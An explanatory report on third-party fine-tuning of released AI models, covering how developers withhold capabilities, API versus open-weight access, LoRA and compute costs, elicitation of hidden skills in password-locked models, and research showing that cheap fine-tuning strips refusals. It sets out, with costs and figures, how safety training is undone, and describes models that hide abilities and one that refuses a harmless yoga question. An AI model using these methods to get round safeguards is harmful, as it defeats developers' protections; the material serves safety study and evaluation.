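# Third-party fine-tuning and the capabilities withheld when an AI model is released

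## What developers withhold at release, and who can train the model afterwards

Third-party fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model by someone other than its developer. A law firm may fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that drafts follow the house style, and a university group may fine-tune one on a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can change almost any behaviour of a model, including the restrictions its developer imposed. Most released models have some restrictions, in that they decline certain requests or handle certain subjects badly because the developer suppressed the knowledge or never supplied it. Whether those restrictions survive fine-tuning by third parties depends on how the developer made them and what kind of access the third parties have.

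### How a model acquires its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units in layers, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set them in pretraining. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For text, the network usually learns to predict the next word or word fragment. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

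Pretraining produces a base model. The model has learned grammar, chess openings and a fair amount of tax law, because knowing these helps it predict what people wrote, but it is a poor assistant and may well follow a question with another question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies pretraining as the key stage at which a model forms its core knowledge. Anything the developer does afterwards therefore acts on a network that already contains a great deal of knowledge.

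The training that follows pretraining is much smaller. Developers give the base model worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Much of this training teaches the model to answer in the expected form and to decline what the developer wants it to decline, but it also adds ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

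When an outsider fine-tunes a model, the operation is technically the same. The outsider starts from the finished weights and chooses the examples.

### Four reasons why a model gives no tax advice

Suppose a developer releases an assistant that gives no tax advice, so a user who asks whether a home office is deductible gets no useful answer. The assistant could have come to behave this way for four quite different reasons.

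The most familiar way to withhold a capability is refusal training. To withhold tax advice, for example, a developer trains the model on examples in which someone asks about tax and the reply politely declines. This changes how the model responds to tax questions but doesn't erase the deduction rules it learned in pretraining, so it could still state them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to estimate the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. They report that this difference grows with model size. This is what one would expect if refusal training leaves capabilities in place, because larger models have more capabilities to withhold.

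In unlearning, the developer takes a model that already has the knowledge and trains it to do badly on tax questions while still answering others well. The model mostly keeps the knowledge, even though it appears ignorant. Bengio and colleagues describe unlearning as a way to suppress a capability and call robustness a persistent challenge, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the techniques obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. A fairly direct test is to teach the model a little tax law and measure how fast it improves. A model that had really lost the subject should need about as much teaching as one that never learned it, so quick recovery means the knowledge was still in the weights. Current methods do poorly on this test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that the best of them resist only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, meaning several hundred updates to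 the weights by someone trying to undo the safeguard.

With data filtering, the developer acts earlier, removing material on a subject such as tax from the pretraining data. The model never learns the subject, so anyone who wants tax advice from it has to teach it. This is why Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the main experimental support. It tested models pretrained without text on biological hazards, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining achieved.

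Still, filtering a subject out of the training data does not entirely keep it out of the weights. A filter that has to work on web-scale text in many languages will let some tax material through. Even a model that never saw a tax code has learned about percentages, bookkeeping and the way statutes define their terms, so it needs less training to learn tax than a blank network would. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this argument formally. Leaving out a dataset can reduce to zero the information the weights carry about that dataset without constraining related knowledge that transfers to the same task. The paper's experiments also cast doubt on how much of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from the filtering itself. Filtering also limits only the model's own knowledge, as Tse and colleagues point out, and does not stop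 the model from using information supplied later. If someone includes a tax guide with a question, a filtered model may answer from the guide.

The remaining case involves no safeguard. The model was trained on plenty of tax law and would discuss it freely, but nobody trained it to do an adviser's job, which includes asking for missing facts, choosing the right form and carrying the figures through a long return without errors. The weights contain the relevant knowledge, but they may contain only part of the skill or none of it. Fine-tuning can then either bring out an ability that the model already has but does not show, which is called elicitation, or teach it something new, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) mentions a programming example in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on expert demonstrations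 led to a state-of-the-art score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems.

A model may lack a skill because the developer deliberately left it out or just had no reason to train it. The difference hardly matters to an outsider with suitable data, but it does to a developer who wants the skill to stay missing. Most defences aim to preserve refusals or general good conduct and don't stop a model from learning new skills. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies the harder problem of whether a developer can prepare a model before release so that later training on innocuous data fails to give it one designated capability, while the model otherwise works normally.

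### Two routes for outsiders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts access to models into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders can train a model only at the fourth level or above, and they can do so in two ways.

One way to train a model after release is through a fine-tuning API, a service that the provider runs. The customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs and sets a few parameters, such as the number of passes through the data. The provider then trains a private version of the model and hosts it. The customer never holds the weights and may not learn how they were changed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface left the underlying training method unspecified. The service was easy to use and cheap, and one job in that study cost $17.42.

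The other route is to download the weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. The weights are enough for fine-tuning. The lecture's timeline of important open-weight models runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

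Not everyone who can download a model can retrain it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run what others have prepared, from skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine with tools such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed). Professional teams can retrain the whole model, and a few actors have resources comparable to the developer's own. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power just to run. This limits who can first modify them, but anyone who succeeds can post the modified model for others to download.

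The two routes differ most in what the provider can see. With an API, the provider can see the training data before training starts and the requests that customers later send to the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that the team's job log recorded a safety evaluation, and that partway through the experiment OpenAI warned the team by email that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign text. The provider still knows little about what customers do with the model's answers. Once weights are public, the developer cannot monitor use, spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Tse and colleagues can offer only indirect signs, such as derivatives that people post publicly or abuse of similar hosted models.

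Providers that can see customers' training data run classifiers over uploaded datasets and reject those with too much harmful content, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes. They also choose which models customers can train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as its example of a model that customers can fine-tune, but one customer reported in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that they could find only variants of the older GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Even with these controls, Tse and colleagues observe, customers' fine-tuning can override safeguards in hosted models. With downloaded weights, a licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has no technical means of stopping a training run on someone else's computer.

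The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it by switching it off. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. The company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service and will keep other fine-tuned models running only until it retires their base models. Customers who paid for the training have no copy of their own. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take down an open-weight model, which hinders casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no one can recall copies that people have already saved. Developers can release a corrected version, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

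A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages and left this irreversible step until last. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

### Safeguards around the model

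A developer can also keep an assistant from giving tax advice without changing the model. Commercial products are systems built around models. ChatGPT, for instance, combines models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. That software can include a filter, often a second, smaller model, that checks each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. The main model could still be able to discuss deductions, but the filter would catch the question, and the user would notice no difference from a change to the model itself.

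The provider runs a fine-tuning customer's version of the model on its own machines, so it can keep that filter in place. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the system around it. The developer may publish a filter alongside the weights, but the downloader decides whether to run it, and Bengio and colleagues call such external safeguards trivial to disable. Tse and colleagues still see some use in them, against accidental misuse and unsophisticated users, and as a starting point for companies that want to build a safe product. On either route, filters cannot prevent a change to the weights, because they act only on the text that goes in and comes out.

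Defenders of open release accept much of this. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, grants that filters and closed weights, which help preserve refusals, measurably lower risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also grants that keeping a model closed lets a firm monitor for misuse and suspend users. It objects to treating these controls as the primary defence against catastrophe, when many other actors could help prevent it.

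After an open release, the developer can rely only on what is in the weights. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is then the only mitigation that still applies, but this understates the value of data filtering, which their own framework rates highly. On the day of release, a refusal, a suppressed subject and a subject that was never in the data can look much the same to someone who asks about that subject. The differences appear when someone starts training the model, because these limits differ in recovery cost, the amount of computing needed to fine-tune a limited model until it performs as it would have without the limit. How much does a limit set at release still restrict a model once others can train it?

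## How fine-tuning adds a skill, and what it costs

Recovery cost is what someone pays to restore a withheld ability through fine-tuning, so judging it requires knowing what fine-tuning does inside a model and what people usually pay for it. Harmless examples can show both, because the training works the same way whether the aim is to write tidier contracts or to restore an ability the developer withheld.

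### Training on example answers

A law firm that wants a model to draft in its house style starts with pairs of texts. Each pair has an instruction, such as a request for a confidentiality clause, and the clause the firm's lawyers would write in reply. The training program gives the model the instruction and the beginning of the clause, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The lower the probability of the token the lawyers used, the larger the error. The program works out which way to change each weight to make that token more likely, then moves all the weights a little in those directions. After enough pairs, the model drafts in the house style without a style guide in its prompt.

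Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the quantity that the program tries to make small as

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y|x)]

Here x is the instruction, y is the example answer, θ is the weights, and E is an average over all the examples. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the error, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so less probable tokens add more.

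Li and Liu argue that this method can teach a model something new, although people often call it imitation and assume that it can't. The formula doesn't restrict where the answers come from, so experts, a stronger model, or a program that searched for hours may have produced them. A model trained on those answers can learn behaviour that it would rarely or never have produced by itself. But it can't discover the desired behaviour through this kind of training if none of the examples contains it.

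### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers instead of examples to copy, and Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a simple version. The model attempted each of about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times. A grader marked each attempt right or wrong, and the program subtracted the problem's average mark from each attempt's mark. Training then made attempts with above-average marks more likely and those with below-average marks less likely. If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, their marks all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

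Marking an answer right or wrong gives the model very little information, whereas an example answer gives it something to learn from at every token. Thinking Machines Lab counts each mark as one bit, for a total of 320,000 bits over the entire run.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Li and Liu show that the best result under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

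p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the probability before training, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β at 0.2, training can raise the success rate to about 13%. With β at 0.1 it reaches about 96%. A rare success can thus become routine rather suddenly, but an answer whose probability was zero stays at zero whatever the reward.

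Many developers train a model on example answers first, then use reinforcement learning with a grader. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) splits the final score after both stages into the base model's performance, the gain from the examples and the gain from reinforcement learning, and compares each gain with the computing it took.

### A small correction to fixed weights

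In their original form both methods adjust every weight, which takes a great deal of memory, because the training program has to keep several further numbers for each one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, proposed leaving the weights alone and learning a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA uses

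W′ = W + BA

The matrix B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added together. W stays fixed and only B and A change. B starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the original. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant.)

B and A hold few numbers because each is narrow on one side, and the length of that side is called the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. The correction can then act in only 16 of 4,096 independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning needs few directions, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350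 gigabytes, and in one configuration the file that held the customised part shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can add BA to W permanently, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

How well LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends mainly on how much the model has to learn. Thinking Machines Lab tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but learned less efficiently once a dataset exceeded what the added matrices could hold. In reinforcement learning, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. This fits the count of bits, because even at rank 1 LoRA adds about 3 million numbers to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when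 the resulting models score equally well.

### The computing bill

A simple rule gives the computing needed for a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

"Parameters" here means the number of weights. The estimate of six operations per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out the corrections takes about four more operations, for a total of six.

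By the rule, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of legal text (roughly 75 million words) takes 6 × 8 billion × 100 million, or 4.8 × 10¹⁸, operations. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip (GPU), manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak, the run takes 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours, on one chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, so the run would cost about $10.

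The same assumptions give the following figures for other runs on the same model. The pretraining figure is based on an assumed 15 trillion tokens, which is realistic for a model of this size.

| Run on an 8-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on legal text | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 | $10 |
| Fine-tuning on a very large legal collection | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 330 | $1,000 |
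| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

Pretraining takes 150,000 times as much computing as the small fine-tuning run. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, but even if the hourly price doubled, the small run would still cost only $20.

LoRA lowers the cost further because the program doesn't have to calculate corrections for weights that stay fixed. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for programmers, puts the computing required at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning tends to cost more because the model has to write all the attempts that the grader marks. If the 320,000 attempts in Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics run had averaged 1,000 tokens, writing them and learning from them would have taken an 8-billion-parameter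 model about 14 H100 hours, or about $40. The true figure would probably be higher, since chips work less efficiently when a model writes than when it trains.

These sums exclude failed runs, data preparation and salaries, which for a small project may well exceed the computing bill. However, AI models are becoming able to do part of the skilled work. PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can further train other models. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) reports that a better harness, the software that directs an agent's work, raised the average score on this test from 30.3 to 37.2 with GLM-5.2 as the agent and from 35.7 to 42.3 with Claude Opus 4.8.

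### How much improvement a small run can buy

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to compare such costs with the benefits. They collected published results on techniques that improve a finished model. Since a gain of five points on one test can't be compared with five points on another, they converted each gain into the factor by which a developer would have had to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement. They called this factor the compute-equivalent gain.

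One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, whose pretraining took an estimated 20 times as much computing. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, while the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing used in its pretraining. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used in pretraining.

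Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human examples and ratings, had a gain of more than 3,900 in following instructions but none on many other language tests.

Several techniques in the survey changed only the prompt or the surrounding software, not the model's weights. Later experiments have measured the effect of such additions more directly. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds, programs that structure how a model works through a task, on GPT-5.4-mini. The best scaffold produced a large and reliable gain across 3,900 test items, and scaffolds built by stronger models helped more than those GPT-5.4-mini built for itself.

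*Humains-Junior* (2025) tested a scaffold and fine-tuning separately and together. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model scored 55.0% on 500 factual questions with neither. Fine-tuning alone left the score at 55.0%, and the scaffold alone raised it to 58.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. With both, the model scored 72.7%. A test of the fine-tuned model without the scaffold would therefore have shown no gain from the training.

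Because outsiders can improve a model after release, Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protective measures while the model is still some way below the level they consider dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for its explanation of how it allows for later enhancements, because the company acknowledged the uncertainty but didn't state how large a margin it left.

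### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

Li and Liu distinguish teaching from elicitation by using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited number of attempts and limited computing. Elicitation makes some behaviours in this set more likely, while teaching, which they call "creation", adds new ones. The limits are needed because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so without them almost any behaviour would already be in the set.

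Some abilities appear on nearly every attempt. Others appear only once in many attempts, and these are the easiest to mistake for new ones after training. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries looks incapable on a test that allows one try, so training can seem to transform it. Tasks that need a long chain of unlikely steps are harder still. Li and Liu accept that the boundary between existing and new abilities shifts with the number of attempts a tester can make, so the distinction is one of degree. It still affects the cost of training, because a few examples may be enough to bring out an existing ability, whereas teaching a subject takes material that covers it.

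In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities that models already had, so that they could be sure they were measuring elicitation. They trained capable models with about 7 billion parameters to solve problems as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, including its mistakes. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the models without the password. Their main tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 explanations of errors in code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

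On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides little information to train on. Training on examples from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. When Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a grader and no examples, the models still recovered most of their ability in programming and in explaining errors. They recovered less in mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer for the grader to reward.

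The researchers tested whether a lock is easy to remove only when it is added at the end of training. They used tiny models, of 18 million parameters, that had the lock from the start of their training. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much.

A tester who only questioned a locked model would have recorded the weak model's score and had no reason to suspect more. A test without fine-tuning therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and the true level may be far higher. Fine-tuning makes the test much stronger, but only with good examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models surpassed that model but often stayed well below their hidden level. They point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude.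 Some developers now include fine-tuning in their checks before release. Thinking Machines Lab did so for its open-weight model Inkling, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

The experiment probably makes elicitation look easier than it often is, because the researchers had trained the hidden skills to a high level just before locking them. An ability that a model picked up incidentally during pretraining may be harder to elicit. Experiments on password-locked models also can't measure how much an outsider could teach a model that never had the skill.

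### Outsiders who added a skill

Companies that pay for fine-tuning have reported clear gains. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes the case of SK Telecom, a South Korean operator that wanted GPT-4 to handle customer service in Korean. After SK Telecom worked with OpenAI for a few weeks, the satisfaction score rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5, and the model was 33% better at recognising what a customer wanted.

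The same announcement describes a much larger project for Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers. Harvey had tried better prompts, document search and ordinary fine-tuning, but none of them gave the model enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI then trained a custom model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. Factual responses rose by 83%, and lawyers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. These are a vendor's figures, and the announcement doesn't give the starting rate for the 83% increase. Harvey was also only partly an outsider, since OpenAI's staff changed every stage of the training. Still, this looks much more like teaching than the password experiments do, and it took a correspondingly large amount of text.

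Baseten (2025), which sells computing services for AI models, ran a medical experiment that lies between the two in scale. It trained models as clinical scribes on up to 30,000 examples, each with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. LoRA at rank 8 or above performed as well as full fine-tuning, even on the largest set. Under the assumptions above, each pass through that set's roughly 180 million tokens would cost about $18 in computing for an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment compared training methods and does not show whether a doctor could rely on the notes.

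The best-known military case is ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers built it on Meta's open-weight, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned the model for dialogue and question answering on military subjects, for intelligence work. They wrote that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also describes it as apparently successful in demonstrations.

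That result can't show how much the fine-tuning added. The researchers didn't explain how they measured performance, and the reported comparison was with other models rather than with Llama 2 before fine-tuning. Reuters could not confirm the model's abilities, and the researchers didn't state in the paper whether anyone had put it into service.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT had gained much, because its fine-tuning data consisted of only 100,000 military dialogue records and models normally learn from trillions of tokens. This is a good reason to doubt that ChatBIT acquired much new military knowledge, but a weaker reason to doubt that it became more useful to an analyst, since a small set of examples can be enough to bring out what a model already knows and put it in the form a user wants.

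The case shows that Meta's terms, which forbade military use, didn't prevent researchers with military ties from adapting the model. The cost of computing was hardly an obstacle either. If the records averaged 500 tokens, one training pass through them would take less than three H100 hours, or about $8 at the current price.

### Data, forgetting and newer models

When computing costs $10, the data is usually harder to obtain. SK Telecom could use its own customer conversations, while Harvey's project needed a very large body of case law and feedback from lawyers. Someone without such material can ask a stronger model to write examples, but that model must already be good at the task. A grader can replace examples only where answers are easy to check and the model being trained sometimes succeeds, so this approach suits programming better than, say, legal strategy.

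Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. The updates that improve contract drafting change weights the model uses for other tasks, and the training program measures only the error on contracts. Engineers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting, and *FFT*, AWS's documentation page on full fine-tuning, warns that small datasets increase the risk. Ericsson (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, summarises experiments by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA forgot less of the old material than full fine-tuning but also learned less of the new programming and mathematics. Both methods lay on the same trade-off curve between learning and forgetting.

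A specialised model also becomes outdated quickly. Meta responded to the ChatBIT report by saying that a single outdated version of Llama was irrelevant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. On that estimate, general models would catch up with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 in about eight months and a gain of 20 in about sixteen. These times are rough, because general progress doesn't reach every specialism equally, and it won't teach a new model the contents of a firm's private files. But the owner of a good dataset can train a newer model of the same size on the same examples for about another $10.

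## Why refusals weaken when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, just as it can damage its other abilities. Training on a few harmful examples can remove most refusals, and even training on only harmless examples can make them less frequent.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) established both points in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used each of the routes open to outsiders, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 from downloaded weights. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored a 5.

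In the study's test of deliberate attacks, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of explicitly harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. None of the 330 test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had largely stopped refusing rather than memorised particular answers. By contrast, developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training.

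The researchers then trained both models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind a customer might use to make a model more helpful. They made a single pass through each collection and followed the official recommendations for Llama 2. With one collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. With another, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suspected that safety training had covered these subjects less well, though uneven pretraining data could also explain the pattern.

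Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals less than fine-tuning meant to remove them, but it is harder to guard against because a provider that screens uploaded data for harmful content will find nothing to reject.

In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had cut the 70-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmful requests to about 1% for under $200. They found that the model kept its general abilities on two tests.

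### The first few words of an answer

Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes a model's responses, not its knowledge. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that even the change in responses is mostly limited to the first few tokens of an answer, which they called shallow safety alignment.

The opening of an answer matters because every later token depends on it. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with such phrases, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the base model how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could make it look safe by teaching it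 little more than how to begin one.

The arithmetic shows why this is fragile. If x is a request and h a harmful answer made of tokens h₁ to hₙ, then

P(h|x) = P(h₁|x) · P(h₂…hₙ|x, h₁)

Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with a probability of 0.7 and, once it has begun, completes it with a probability of 0.9. It then gives the harmful answer 63% of the time. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the rate drops to 0.09%, and the model passes almost any test of plain requests. But anything that raises the first probability again brings the harmful answers back.

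Qi and colleagues compared chat versions of Llama and Gemma, Google's open-weight model, with their base versions and found that the two differed most in the first few tokens of harmful answers. Common training methods make this likely. People who write example refusals don't write answers that begin to comply and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the grader has little to penalise there.

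Fine-tuning acts most strongly on these same opening tokens. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on harmful examples, these tokens had the largest errors and therefore caused the largest corrections. Six weight updates raised the harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

They also tested this explanation by training Llama 2 to summarise conversations, with and without a heavy penalty on changes to the first five tokens of its responses. Its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% without the penalty but only to 3.2% with it, and the penalised model summarised almost as well (50.1 against 51.7 on the usual score). This is good evidence that changes to the opening tokens account for much of the weakening of refusals. They don't explain all of it, because Gemma's refusals were about as shallow as Llama's, yet the same training without the penalty raised its harmfulness rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

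Safety training can affect later parts of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between the 20th and 100th tokens, on average across three models.

### Where refusal sits inside the model

Researchers have also looked for refusal in the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the average difference between the activations for two kinds of request gives a direction in that space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal depended on one such direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.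 Strengthening that direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because they could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, from help with crimes to questions too incomplete to answer. The sets had clearly different directions in the model's activations. Yet whichever direction was strengthened, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose in nearly the same proportion, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. A single direction is therefore too simple a description of the mechanism, but adjusting one is still largely enough to make a model refuse more or less often.

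Recognising a harmful request also seems to be separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found a distinct direction for each. A model may therefore comply with a request that it still recognises as harmful.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found something similar after harmless fine-tuning. They gave a model extra safety training, then trained it on 100 ordinary examples. Its internal signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended up stronger. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. As with unlearning, this quick recovery suggests that the underlying knowledge had remained in the weights.

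Guo and colleagues attribute the weakening of refusals mainly to the last layers. When they copied the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model, it regained 96.9% of the original's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence about which layers are responsible than it appears, because the final layer's activations nearly determine the next token, so copying them would restore most of the preference whichever layer caused the change.

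Lee, Lee and colleagues trained six models from four families on harmful examples until they almost never refused (*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, October 2026). A simple classifier built on each original model's activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when applied to the fine-tuned model's activations. It worked almost as well on base models that had never had safety training, so the ability to distinguish these requests comes from pretraining.

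The researchers then ran each damaged model alongside its original and replaced the activations at one layer with the original's. Doing this at shallow layers had little effect, but doing it from a certain depth onwards restored the refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, that depth was about halfway through the 32 layers. The obvious defence was to freeze every layer up to that depth so that fine-tuning couldn't change them.

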